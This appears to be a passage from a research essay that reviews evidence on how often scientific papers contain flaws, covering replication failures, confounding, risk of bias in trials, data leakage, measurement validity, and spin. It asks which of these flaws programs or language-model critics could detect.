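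A critic could therefore flag every main result with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, and many of the flagged findings would later fail to replicate, but many others would replicate. Such a warning gives readers reason to be cautious but doesn't identify a consequential flaw, and rewarding an AI critic for it would mostly teach the critic to look at the p-value.

### Failed replications of sound findings

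A replication may miss a real effect by chance. Tyner and colleagues calculated that their studies had a median power of 99.6 per cent, but that is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. If the original effect was exaggerated, the real power was lower. For example, if the true correlation were 0.10, about 35 per cent of replications with 545 people, the median sample size, would miss it.

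Van Aert and colleagues found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a finding replicated. They combined each pair of studies, corrected for the selection of statistically significant original studies, and calculated the probability that the true correlation was zero, small (0.1), medium (0.3) or large (0.5). The probabilities averaged 28 per cent for zero, 32 per cent for small, 26 per cent for medium and 15 per cent for large. For 23 per cent of the pairs, none of the four effect sizes reached a probability of 75 per cent.

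*Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* gives a much lower figure for false findings, at most 6 per cent of the original significant results. An estimated 48 of every 100 tests are significant. The maximum assumes that every real effect is detected, so the 52 non-significant results all come from tests of effects that don't exist. Since 5 per cent of such tests are significant anyway, there must be about 55 of them, including about three false positives, which are 6 per cent of the 48. The range for the estimate of 48 goes as low as 17, which would raise the maximum to 26 per cent.

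The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Van Aert and colleagues allowed only four possible effect sizes, so a true correlation of 0.03 would probably count as zero. They also assumed that the original study and the replication were measuring the same effect. If an effect had disappeared between the two studies, their method would tend to treat it as weak or absent from the start.

Effects sometimes disappear because the world has changed. One SCORE paper examined whether plumbing firms benefited from names that began with "A" or a number, which put them at the top of the Yellow Pages. By the 2020 replication, people looked for plumbers on Google. The replication found no such advantage, but that is no reason to doubt that it once existed.

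*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) proposes that a study is a replication only if any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. By that definition, the 2020 study was not a replication of a claim about the Yellow Pages, though it could count as a replication of a broader claim about the names of firms. Tyner and colleagues give a similar example. If a study in 2009 used President Obama to test a theory about political behaviour, a team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president. The right choice depends on the theory, so the team can't follow a fixed rule.

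Replications do seem to succeed more often when they follow the original study closely. In *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, two language models rated how closely the replications matched the originals for 36 studies with very strong original evidence. Of the 24 replications rated as close, 21 succeeded, compared with six of the other 12. The samples are small, and the models read reports written after the results were known, which may have influenced their ratings.

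Laboratory sciences have the same difficulty. Tyner and colleagues note that about half of well-powered replications in the social sciences had succeeded and effects were about half as large as in the original studies, and that a replication project in preclinical cancer biology had similar results. A laboratory replication can fail because the original result was a false positive or because one of the two teams used a contaminated cell line. Recalculating the published statistics wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

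Some failed replications are also a normal result of exploring new ideas. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that the best replication rate is probably lower early in a line of research than when people are about to apply the findings. A team can test an unlikely idea carefully and still get a false positive by chance, in which case a critic may find no mistake in the paper.

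Excluding these innocent failures raises the estimated share of flawed studies that mechanical checks can catch. If a third of the 51 failed replications came from bad luck or a changed setting, only 34 would reflect a flaw in the original study. Nine papers with a computing failure would then make up as much as 26 per cent of the flawed studies, instead of 18 per cent, even though the checks would have caught no more errors.

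## How common are flaws of design and confounding, and can any check find them?

As in the walking study, a replication that keeps a confounded design can repeat the original mistake, so new data alone won't settle whether a treatment works.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

Suppose 1,000 people catch the same infection and half choose to take a new drug. Of the 500 who take it, 325 recover (65 per cent). Of the 500 who don't, 175 recover (35 per cent).

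Perhaps the drug works, and raises the chance of recovery from 35 to 65 per cent. But it may do nothing at all. Suppose that people who are otherwise healthy recover 80 per cent of the time, with or without the drug, and people with other illnesses recover 20 per cent of the time. If 75 per cent of those who took the drug were otherwise healthy, compared with 25 per cent of those who didn't, a useless drug produces exactly the same totals:

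| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy | 300 of 375 recovered | 100 of 125 recovered |
| Other illnesses | 25 of 125 recovered | 75 of 375 recovered |
| Everyone | 325 of 500 recovered | 175 of 500 recovered |

If the researchers recorded only who took the drug and who recovered, their data would be the same whether or not the drug worked, so no calculation on those data could determine whether it did. A larger sample wouldn't help, because ten times as many people would give the same percentages.

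Recording other illnesses would expose this problem, since healthy people would turn out to recover equally often with and without the drug. But no study records everything, and the two groups could still differ in something unrecorded, such as how early they noticed the infection, which could cause the same problem.

Arithmetic can rule out some hidden factors as the full explanation for a gap in recovery. If the drug does nothing and the hidden factor has two levels, the gap equals the difference in how common the factor is between patients who took the drug and those who didn't, multiplied by the difference the factor makes to recovery. Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the whole 30-point gap. A factor that changed recovery by only 20 points couldn't produce that gap on its own, even if everyone who took the drug had it and nobody else did. The calculation can't show whether a strong enough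 factor exists, because that depends on the patients.

Researchers can also compare the groups on a *control outcome*, one that the treatment could not have affected. If the people who took the drug had also recovered faster from colds the year before, the drug can't be the reason, and the groups probably differed from the start. This check can reveal confounding but can't rule it out, because a hidden factor might affect the infection but not colds. Someone also has to know enough about the illness to pick a sensible control.

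Random assignment supplies the missing evidence. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, about half of each group would have been otherwise healthy, and recovery rates would have been near 50 per cent in both groups if the drug was useless. With 500 people in each group, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about six percentage points.

### How often observational studies and trials disagree

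Comparing randomised trials with observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets which treatment, gives some idea of how often confounding misleads people. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the most careful comparison, RCT-DUPLICATE. The team used American insurance records to try to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials. For each trial, they registered a plan that imitated its patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed.

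They then matched patients who had taken different drugs but whose records suggested the same chance of getting each one, aiming to balance more than 100 characteristics. Four of the trials show how much matching could help and how it could fail. In the table, 0.80 means the outcome occurred at 80 per cent of the rate in the comparison group.

| Trial | Treatment for | Trial result | Records, before matching | Records, after matching |
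|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA-REG | Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET | High blood pressure | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

Before matching, the diabetes drug seemed to prevent 37 per cent of heart attacks and similar events, far more than the 14 per cent in the trial. Matching removed nearly all of the excess, but it moved the estimate for heart failure further from the trial's. Of the 29 comparisons that can be expressed as ratios like these, matching brought 21 closer to the trial result, moved seven further away and left one unchanged. Researchers could not have identified those seven without the trial results.

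By one of the team's measures, two studies agreed if their results differed by no more than chance would produce 95 per cent of the time. Only 75 per cent of the pairs agreed, so something other than chance probably separated about one pair in five.

Much of that disagreement may not have been due to confounding. In the 16 pairs where the records allowed a close imitation of the trial, 88 per cent agreed and the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.93. Among the other 16 pairs, 69 per cent agreed and the correlation was 0.53. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, summarise a later reanalysis of the same project, *Design differences explain variation in results*. In that reanalysis, three features of the trials explained a substantial part of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital (which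 insurance records don't show), patients who stopped their usual medicine when the trial began, and drugs that took a long time to work. An observational study that differs from a trial in these ways may correctly answer a slightly different question.

The close agreement is also a best case. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose main confounders appeared in the records, and they decided which imitations were close after seeing the results. The 2026 review covers a wider range, with 106 pairs from 49 studies, including the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Across all 106 pairs, the correlation was 0.58 and 79 per cent agreed. Among the 62 pairs with a closer imitation, the correlation was 0.83 and 87 per cent agreed.

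Most observational studies don't set out to imitate a particular trial, and their results vary more. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combines 29 reviews that compared observational studies of drugs with trials. On average the results were similar, but 43.2 per cent of the comparisons showed "extreme" differences. In 17.6 per cent, the difference was statistically significant and the results pointed in opposite directions. If the trials were right, roughly one observational result in six would have misled doctors about the direction of the effect. The rate of flaws is probably lower, because some of the researchers had deliberately studied different patients or settings.

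Imitating a trial can also make immortal time bias easier to catch, because researchers have to state in the written plan when follow-up begins, and a program can compare that with the dates in the code.

### Design flaws in randomised trials

Random assignment deals with confounding at the start of a trial, but bias can enter later, for example when patients drop out or report feeling better because they know they got the new treatment. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, asks its reviewers to rate each trial's *risk of bias* as high, low or unclear in several areas, such as how the trial assigned patients and how it handled missing results. A high rating in one area makes the whole trial high risk.

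In *Avoidable waste of research related to inadequate methods in clinical trials*, Yordanov, Dechartres and colleagues (2015) collected the ratings of 1,286 trials and found that 43 per cent were at high risk of bias in at least one area. They re-assessed 200 of the high-risk trials themselves and confirmed the rating for 142.

More recent counts are higher. In *Tolerating bad health research*, Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues (2022) found that 62 per cent of 1,640 trials from randomly chosen Cochrane reviews were at high risk of bias, 30 per cent were unclear and 8 per cent were at low risk. *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* reports almost the same split for another 1,177 trials, with 60 per cent at high risk, 34 per cent unclear and 6 per cent at low risk.

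*Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) shows where the problems are in 20,920 trials, the largest count based on human ratings.

| Aspect of the trial | High risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a random order of assignment | 4.0% | 48.7% |
| Hiding the next assignment from recruiters | 7.2% | 57.5% |
| Keeping patients and staff unaware of who got which treatment (*blinding*) | 33.1% | 30.6% |
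| Missing outcome data | 17.1% | 24.7% |

Reviewers usually chose "unclear" because the paper gave too little detail, so a check that relied on the published text would fail on those trials too. Among trials that reported how they hid assignments, about 17 per cent used a poor method.

The evidence on whether trials are improving is mixed. Dechartres and colleagues found that poor reporting had become less common over time, and bad methods of assignment somewhat less common. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which rated papers with a machine-learning tool, found a similar improvement between 1966 and 2018. But *Tolerating bad health research (part 2)* (2025) re-assessed 140 of the trials in Pirosca's sample and rated 43 per cent of those from the 1990s at high risk, compared with 70 per cent of those from after 2010. That sample is small and covers only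 three countries. Blinding may also explain part of the difference between the studies, since Dechartres and colleagues found that problems with blinding patients and staff had become slightly more common.

### Do assessors agree?

Re-assessing the 140 trials changed the overall rating of 49. Of these, 28 moved to a lower risk and 21 to a higher one, so the changes largely cancelled out and the share at high risk stayed at about 55 per cent. Such a share can therefore be fairly stable even when the ratings of individual trials change.

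Other comparisons are less reassuring. In *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked at 78 trials that appeared in more than one Cochrane review on high blood pressure. The reviews gave the same overall risk-of-bias rating to 56 per cent of the trials. They agreed on whether the order of assignment was properly random in only 24 per cent of cases, although this should be fairly easy to look up. Reviewers disagreed most often because they had taken different information from the same article. Yao and colleagues also cite a larger study of 1,604 trials, in which reviews agreed 81 per cent of the time on random order and 57 per cent on missing data.

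*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports even lower agreement on 108 trials of physical therapy. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 of the trials at high risk of bias, while outside assessors who hadn't seen those ratings rated 31 at high risk. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.02, or almost none. Cochrane has since revised its method, but Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, found low agreement among four people using the new version.

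This matters for training an AI critic on such ratings. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* tests language models on the revised method. The study's human reviewers matched Cochrane's rating of how trials measured their outcomes only 67.5 per cent of the time, so a model that disagreed with Cochrane on a third of the trials might be no worse than a person.

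### How many of these flaws are consequential?

A trial with a high risk of bias can still reach the right conclusion. Hamilton, Arnold and Lilford (2023), in *Bad research is not all bad*, replied to Pirosca and colleagues with examples from their own specialities. Two trials tested whether changes to houses, such as screened doors, prevent malaria. Reviewers rated both as high risk partly because the residents knew whether their houses had been modified, which was unavoidable. A trial of antibiotics for childhood pneumonia was rated high risk because its statistician knew who had received the drug, even though the patients, doctors and researchers did not.

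The clearest case is a 2017 Cochrane review of the new antiviral drugs for hepatitis C. It rated every trial as having a high risk of bias and, partly for that reason, could not determine whether the drugs had any clinical effect. The drugs cure about 97 per cent of patients. A critic who applied the rating rules strictly would have rejected some of the most useful trials in recent medicine.

Pirosca and colleagues argued that their figure was conservative because it ignored whether the trials asked useful questions or measured outcomes that patients care about. Those are fair criticisms of research in general, but a trial can still correctly answer an unimportant question.

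Yordanov and colleagues confirmed 71 per cent of the high ratings they re-assessed. Applying that rate to the 43 per cent of trials rated high gives roughly 31 per cent of all trials. According to Pirosca and colleagues, the two common blinding problems affected 27 and 23 of the 142 confirmed trials. Excluding all 50 lowers the estimate to 20 per cent, if we assume that none of those problems mattered and that those trials had no others. So perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of trials have a design flaw that a second team would confirm and that could plausibly have changed the result. The share in which it did change the result must be smaller, though trials rated "unclear" might add some.

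A program could help with some of these. The most common problem, leaving patients out of the analysis, affected 50 of the 142 trials. Anyone can detect it by subtracting the number analysed from the number assigned, if the paper gives both. Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to each group but analyses only 90 of the treated and 80 of the untreated. Of those analysed, 45 treated patients (50 per cent) and 32 untreated patients (40 per cent) recover. If all the missing treated patients failed to recover and all the missing untreated patients recovered, the true recovery rates would be 45 and 52 per cent, and the treatment would look harmful.

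A program can run that calculation on every trial, but the worst case is rarely realistic. To judge whether the missing patients changed the result, someone has to ask why they left. Their absence matters a great deal if the drug made them ill, but hardly at all if they moved house.

### How a table of ages and weights exposed a flawed trial

Random assignment leaves a statistical pattern in a study's published tables, so a program can test for faulty randomisation without inside knowledge.

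Most trials report each group's characteristics at the start, such as age, weight and blood pressure. If assignment was random, any differences between the groups are due to chance, and a p-value for each difference is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 mean the groups differed more than chance would readily explain, and too many near 1 mean they were suspiciously alike, which can happen when someone invents the numbers.

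John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, used this idea to investigate the researcher Yoshitaka Fujii. According to KAZU (2018), a public radio station, he analysed more than 160 of Fujii's trials and found almost no chance that Fujii had randomised his patients properly. Journals have since retracted more than 160 of Fujii's papers.

Carlisle later applied the test to over 5,000 trials (Bastian, 2018, *A Mediterranean diet trial's retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*). The trials he flagged included PREDIMED, the most influential trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its researchers had reported fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among people who ate the diet with extra olive oil or nuts than among people on a low-fat diet.

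The researchers went back to their records and found serious problems with randomisation, which affected 21 per cent of the participants. For example, some people had been put in the same group as a relative they lived with, and at some clinics everyone had been given the same diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in June 2018 and published a corrected version at the same time, according to *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication* from Harvard's Nutrition Source.

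The test worked because the researchers said they had assigned people at random, which implies that the groups in their tables should differ only by chance. In the example of the useless drug, a table showing that 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other were otherwise healthy would fail the test if the researchers had claimed random assignment. Researchers make no such claim in an observational study, so the same imbalance would show only that the groups differ, as expected.

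A failed test doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong. Among 5,000 perfectly randomised trials, about 50 would fall in the most extreme 1 per cent by chance. A misprint can also make a trial fail. Suppose two groups of 100 people have average ages of 60 and 61, with a standard deviation of 10 years. That difference is ordinary, with a p-value of about 0.48. The standard error of each average is 1 year, and if the paper mislabels this as the standard deviation, the p-value falls below one in a billion. The characteristics in a table are also often related, as weight and waist size are, and treating them as independent evidence exaggerates the result.

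A trial can also pass the test despite a serious flaw. The table describes patients before treatment, so it doesn't show anything that happens afterwards, such as sicker patients dropping out of one group. A few improperly assigned patients may also change the averages too little for the test to detect.

It is doubtful whether the flaws in PREDIMED were consequential. After adjusting for the irregularities, the researchers obtained results that were "essentially unchanged", according to NEJM Journal Watch. But a fifth of the participants had not been properly randomized, and statistical adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. The evidence that the diet itself prevented heart attacks and strokes is therefore somewhat weaker than it had seemed.

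### Data leakage in machine learning

*Data leakage* is a common design flaw in machine learning that code can often expose. Researchers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest, to estimate how it will perform on new cases. Leakage occurs when information that the model wouldn't have in real use gets into training or testing and makes its accuracy look better than it is.

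In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected surveys of this and related mistakes. The surveys found problems in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and all 62 in a review of radiology. People tend to survey a field when they already suspect trouble, so these figures aren't estimates for machine learning as a whole. They also don't show how many papers would have reached a different conclusion without the mistakes.

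A program can detect some kinds of leakage and also measure how much they inflate a result. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test scans, 300 of which are copies of scans in its training data. It classifies all the copies correctly, but only 70 per cent of the new scans. Its reported accuracy is therefore 79 per cent (300 copies plus 490 new scans, out of 1,000). Without the copies, its accuracy is 70 per cent. If the paper claims that the model beats radiologists who score 75 per cent, the flaw is consequential, and anyone with the data can confirm it.

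Other kinds need different checks:

| Kind of leakage | What a program can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of training cases in the test data | Compare the two sets | Whether near-copies count |
| Scans from one patient in both sets | Compare patient numbers | Whether the model is meant for new patients |
| Training on later data than the test data | Compare dates | Whether the model is meant to predict the future |
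| Using test cases to choose the model's inputs | Shuffle the outcomes and rerun the code | Whether the leak explains the main result |
| An input that gives away the answer | Flag inputs that predict unusually well | Whether the input would be available in real use |

Shuffling the outcomes works because it destroys any real link between them and the inputs. Suppose researchers measure 10,000 genes in 50 patients, pick the 20 genes that best match who fell ill, and only then set aside ten patients as a test. With so many genes, some will match by luck, and the researchers have chosen them partly for how well they match the test patients. The model may then do well on the test even if no gene has anything to do with the illness. If someone shuffles the record of who fell ill and reruns the whole analysis many times, a sound procedure should do about as well as guessing, on average. If the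 analysis keeps doing much better, the test patients' outcomes have influenced the choice of genes.

Shuffling won't detect an input that gives away the answer, because it breaks the link between that input and the answer too. Suppose a model predicts who will develop high blood pressure, and one of its inputs is whether the patient takes tablets for it. The code may be correct, with no patient in both the training and test sets. A program can flag that the tablets predict the diagnosis suspiciously well, but a good laboratory test might do the same for legitimate reasons. To tell the two apart, someone has to know that doctors usually prescribe the tablets after making the diagnosis.

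## How common are invalid measures and overstated conclusions, and can any check find them?

Even if a study has a sound design, correct code and correct numbers, it may measure the wrong thing, or its authors may claim more than they found.

### A theory-of-mind test that may partly measure vocabulary

*Measurement validity* is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They often measure it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and pick the word that best fits each expression from four options, such as "playful", "comforting", "irritated" and "bored". In *What’s the Link Between Theory of Mind and Other Cognitive Abilities*, each expected answer earns one point and the total is converted to a percentage. An adult who gets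 27 of the 36 photographs right scores 75 per cent, and anyone with the answer sheet can confirm the score.

Picking the right word on the test also requires knowing what the words mean. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, developed a short form of the test and found that its scores were strongly related to vocabulary, but only moderately related to empathy and to recognising emotions. A researcher who finds that people with a high IQ do well on the test might conclude that intelligence helps people understand each other, when people who know more words may just do better on both tests. A replication with the same test would give the same result. The problem could affect many studies, since *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* reports that more than 250 had used the test.

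### What a program can calculate about a scale

The most common statistic for a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, which measures *internal consistency*, or how closely people's answers to the different questions agree. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.70.

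A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure a single thing. Suppose a stress questionnaire has ten questions about worry and ten about back pain. Answers within each set correlate at 0.5, and the two sets are unrelated. The average correlation across all 190 pairs of questions is 0.24, which gives an alpha of 0.86. A high alpha also doesn't show that the questions measure the right thing. Twenty ways of asking whether someone is in a bad mood would give a very high alpha, but the total would be a poor measure of stress.

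*Factor analysis* looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, so it could separate worry from back pain. Someone still has to decide what each group means. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, applied it to nine sets of eyes test scores, each covering 558 to 9,267 people. Internal consistency was acceptable in six of the nine. But neither of the two structures suggested by theory fitted any of the nine, and the team could not find a better one with several groups of questions.

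Researchers can also compare a scale with other measures. Scores should agree closely with tests of the same thing and less closely with tests of different things, so the eyes test's link with vocabulary is a warning sign. But the link doesn't prove that the test is invalid, because people who are good at reading emotions may also learn more words for them. The other tests may also be flawed.

Running several of these checks is much more informative than running one. *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* reports that 88 per cent of 26 scales seemed valid on internal consistency alone, but contrasts this with the results of a fuller set of tests. A scale that fails such tests is probably flawed, but it could pass them all and still consistently measure the wrong thing.

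### How often authors give evidence of validity

Most studies count missing evidence of validity, because it is easier to count than invalid measures. In *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017) examined 35 articles from a leading psychology journal. The articles used 433 different scales and cited no earlier source for 46 per cent of them. Researchers had modified 19 per cent of the scales that did have a source, so the original evidence might no longer apply.

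For the 301 scales with more than one question, Flake and colleagues recorded the statistical evidence in each methods section:

| Evidence in the methods section | Scales with a cited source (177) | Scales without one (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, usually alpha | 78% | 81% |
| Factor analysis | 21% | 2% |
| Neither | 18% | 19% |

For 18 of the 22 scales that combined several others, the authors gave alpha as their only justification. Alpha can't justify combining scales, since the worry and back pain example would have passed that test too.

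*Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (Goos, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examined 77 measures from well-known psychology studies and their replications. The original authors gave evidence of validity for 21.1 per cent of the measures with several questions, and the replicators for 14.3 per cent. An earlier study of a different set of replications found lower rates, 9.3 and 6.2 per cent. Replicators sometimes changed the measure drastically, as when one team cut a 48-question measure of conscientiousness to two questions.

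A scale may work well without published evidence, or badly in a new setting despite a respectable citation. Goos and colleagues could directly test how well 19 measures worked because the replication teams had shared people's answers to each question. On average, about 35 laboratories had used each measure. One standard method found a single factor in 62.9 per cent of the laboratory samples and two or more in 27.0 per cent, and it produced no result for the rest. Every measure failed to produce a single factor in at least one laboratory. None of the seven measures suitable for a stricter analysis met all its criteria.

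These results are stronger evidence of a problem than a missing citation is, but they don't show that any particular conclusion is wrong. The criteria are rules of thumb, and a crude measure can sometimes detect a real effect. The original authors reported reliability more often for measures that turned out to be reliable, so a missing reliability report is a mild warning sign.

A program could search a paper for a validation study or a factor analysis and flag the paper if that evidence is missing. If it had each participant's answers, it could run the factor analysis itself and detect a scale with a poor structure. Neither check could establish whether the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test measures theory of mind.

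### Benchmarks for language models

AI researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. These raise the same question of validity. For example, a benchmark that borrows problems from a maths exam that bans calculators will contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. The developers presented some evidence of validity for 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks. They defined what they wanted to measure for 78.2 per cent, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. The reviewers' judgements also varied, with agreement corrected for chance averaging 0.52 on 46 papers that two people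 reviewed.

As with psychological scales, a lack of evidence doesn't make a benchmark invalid. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for more direct signs of invalidity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. The clearest problem was with BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark whose rankings were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial model releases, so a developer could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias.

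Computing the correlations is mechanical, but Desai and colleagues first had to decide which benchmarks were supposed to measure the same concept. They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be invalid, or their developers may have had different but reasonable ideas of what the label meant.

### Spin in reports of clinical trials

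*Overclaiming* is stating a stronger or broader conclusion than the evidence supports. Medical researchers call it *spin* when authors make a treatment look better than the results justify. They usually look for it in trials that found no statistically significant difference in the *primary outcome*, the main result the trial was designed to measure.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The disease progressed at 0.92 times the rate on treatment A as on treatment B, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The trial report's original conclusion was that A was "at least as effective" as B. For a 2014 experiment, Boutron and colleagues changed this to "not more effective" and left the main result unchanged. The interval allows for progression 14 per cent faster on A, so the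 original wording seems too strong. A doctor might defend it if a difference of that size would be acceptable in exchange for, say, fewer side effects, but readers can't determine that from the results table.

Estimates of how common spin is usually start from a 2010 study by Boutron and colleagues. According to Yun and colleagues, that study found spin in about 60 per cent of the abstracts of trials with a non-significant primary outcome. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of studies of spin, gives a median of 60.5 per cent across five samples.

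Later counts of spin vary by field. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found it in 57 per cent of 93 abstracts. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 53 per cent of 66 abstracts on allergy and immunology. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 78 per cent of 51 abstracts, and *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 35 per cent of 71 trials. Part of this variation may reflect how strict the raters were.

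In the cardiovascular trials, 42 of the 93 abstracts (45 per cent) had spin in the concluding section, and another 11 had it only elsewhere. These figures exclude trials that succeeded. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 250 cancer trials from major journals, of which 104 (41.6 per cent) had missed their primary outcome. If 45 per cent of those had spin in their conclusions, that would be about 19 per cent of all the trials. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines data from two fields and leaves out spin in successful trials.

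Some forms of spin are much easier to check than others. In the myeloma trials, raters most often found optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". It appeared in 20 of the 71 trials, while 12 emphasised secondary outcomes and three omitted outcomes. A program can compare the outcomes in the conclusion with the planned ones, but a reader has to judge whether the language is too optimistic for the result.

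### Causal language in observational studies

In observational research, overclaiming often means implying that one thing causes another when the study has shown only that they occur together. The hypothetical walking study, for example, might report that walkers "had lower stress" and then recommend that employers encourage lunchtime walks. The recommendation makes sense only if walking reduces stress, which confounding leaves in doubt.

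*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 observational papers from 18 prominent journals. Two reviewers independently rated how strongly the main sentence in each abstract implied causation, and a third made the final decision. In the final ratings, 13.8 per cent of the sentences were rated as not implying causation, 34.2 per cent as implying it weakly, 33.2 per cent moderately and 18.7 per cent strongly. About a third of the abstracts recommended an action, and 44.5 per cent of those recommendations implied causation more strongly than the main sentence did.

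People find it much easier to agree on what a trial found than on what a sentence implies. Haber's two independent reviewers gave the same rating only 35.1 per cent of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.29. The two people who classified the cancer trials for Koechli and colleagues agreed 97.2 per cent of the time on whether a trial had met its primary outcome. They had two options and Haber's reviewers had four, but the gap is still large.

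The moderate or strong causal language in 52 per cent of the papers is not necessarily an overclaim, because an observational study can sometimes provide good evidence of a cause. Haber and colleagues reject the idea that only randomised trials can. A reader has to judge a study's design as well as its language to decide whether the wording goes too far.

### Searching for causal words

A program could search the conclusions of non-experimental papers for causal verbs, but a simple list of verbs would work badly. In Haber's sample, reviewers saw moderate or strong causal implications in about 607 papers, but only 16 papers used "cause" in the phrase linking the two variables or in its modifiers. Searching for "cause" there would therefore find at most 2.6 per cent of those 607 papers.

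Adding more words creates the opposite problem. "Associate" was the main linking word in 45.7 per cent of the abstracts, and 26 of 47 reviewers thought it implied some causation. The same word can also describe a difference in one sentence and claim an effect in another, as "lower" does in "people who walk had lower stress" and "walking lowered stress".

Authors can also avoid causal language without changing what they mean. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* notes that *JAMA* allows such language only for randomised trials. The study found the term "risk factor" in 59 of 66 papers, and some authors used it for things they thought doctors should try to change.

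### Comparing the conclusion with the results

To check for spin, Koechli and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model, whether each of the 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. They first showed it only the conclusion, and later the title and full abstract. If o1 answered yes for a failed trial based on the conclusion alone, but no after it was given the abstract, the conclusion might be misleading.

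The check flagged ten trials. Six had conclusions that left out the primary outcome, one emphasised a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms, because the model misidentified the comparison treatment, which did better, as the new one.

Ten is a small share of the 104 trials that missed their primary outcome, since human raters in other studies usually found spin in around half. These journals may publish less spin, but the method probably misses a lot of it. For example, it would miss a conclusion that admits the failure and then calls the results "encouraging", because the model would correctly infer that the trial had failed.

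Another approach is to compare the outcomes researchers planned with those they reported. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested small open models on 2,496 pairs of outcomes. The best combination was right 90 per cent of the time, but 79 per cent of the pairs were different, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right 79 per cent of the time. One can work out from the published scores that the best combination judged about 21 per cent of the matching pairs to be different and about 7 per cent of the different pairs to match. Larger models would probably do better. Older models that other researchers had trained specially for the task did better, although on an easier version of the data.

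Even the correct answers depended on judgement. A human annotator accepted "glycaemic control" as a match for a particular blood sugar measurement, but rejected "systolic BP" as a match for "blood pressure" because systolic pressure is only part of blood pressure.

### Asking a language model to find spin

Language models can also look for spin directly. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 60 abstracts from the 2014 experiment, half with spin and half rewritten without it. The models averaged 67 per cent accuracy; guessing would give 50. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97 per cent.

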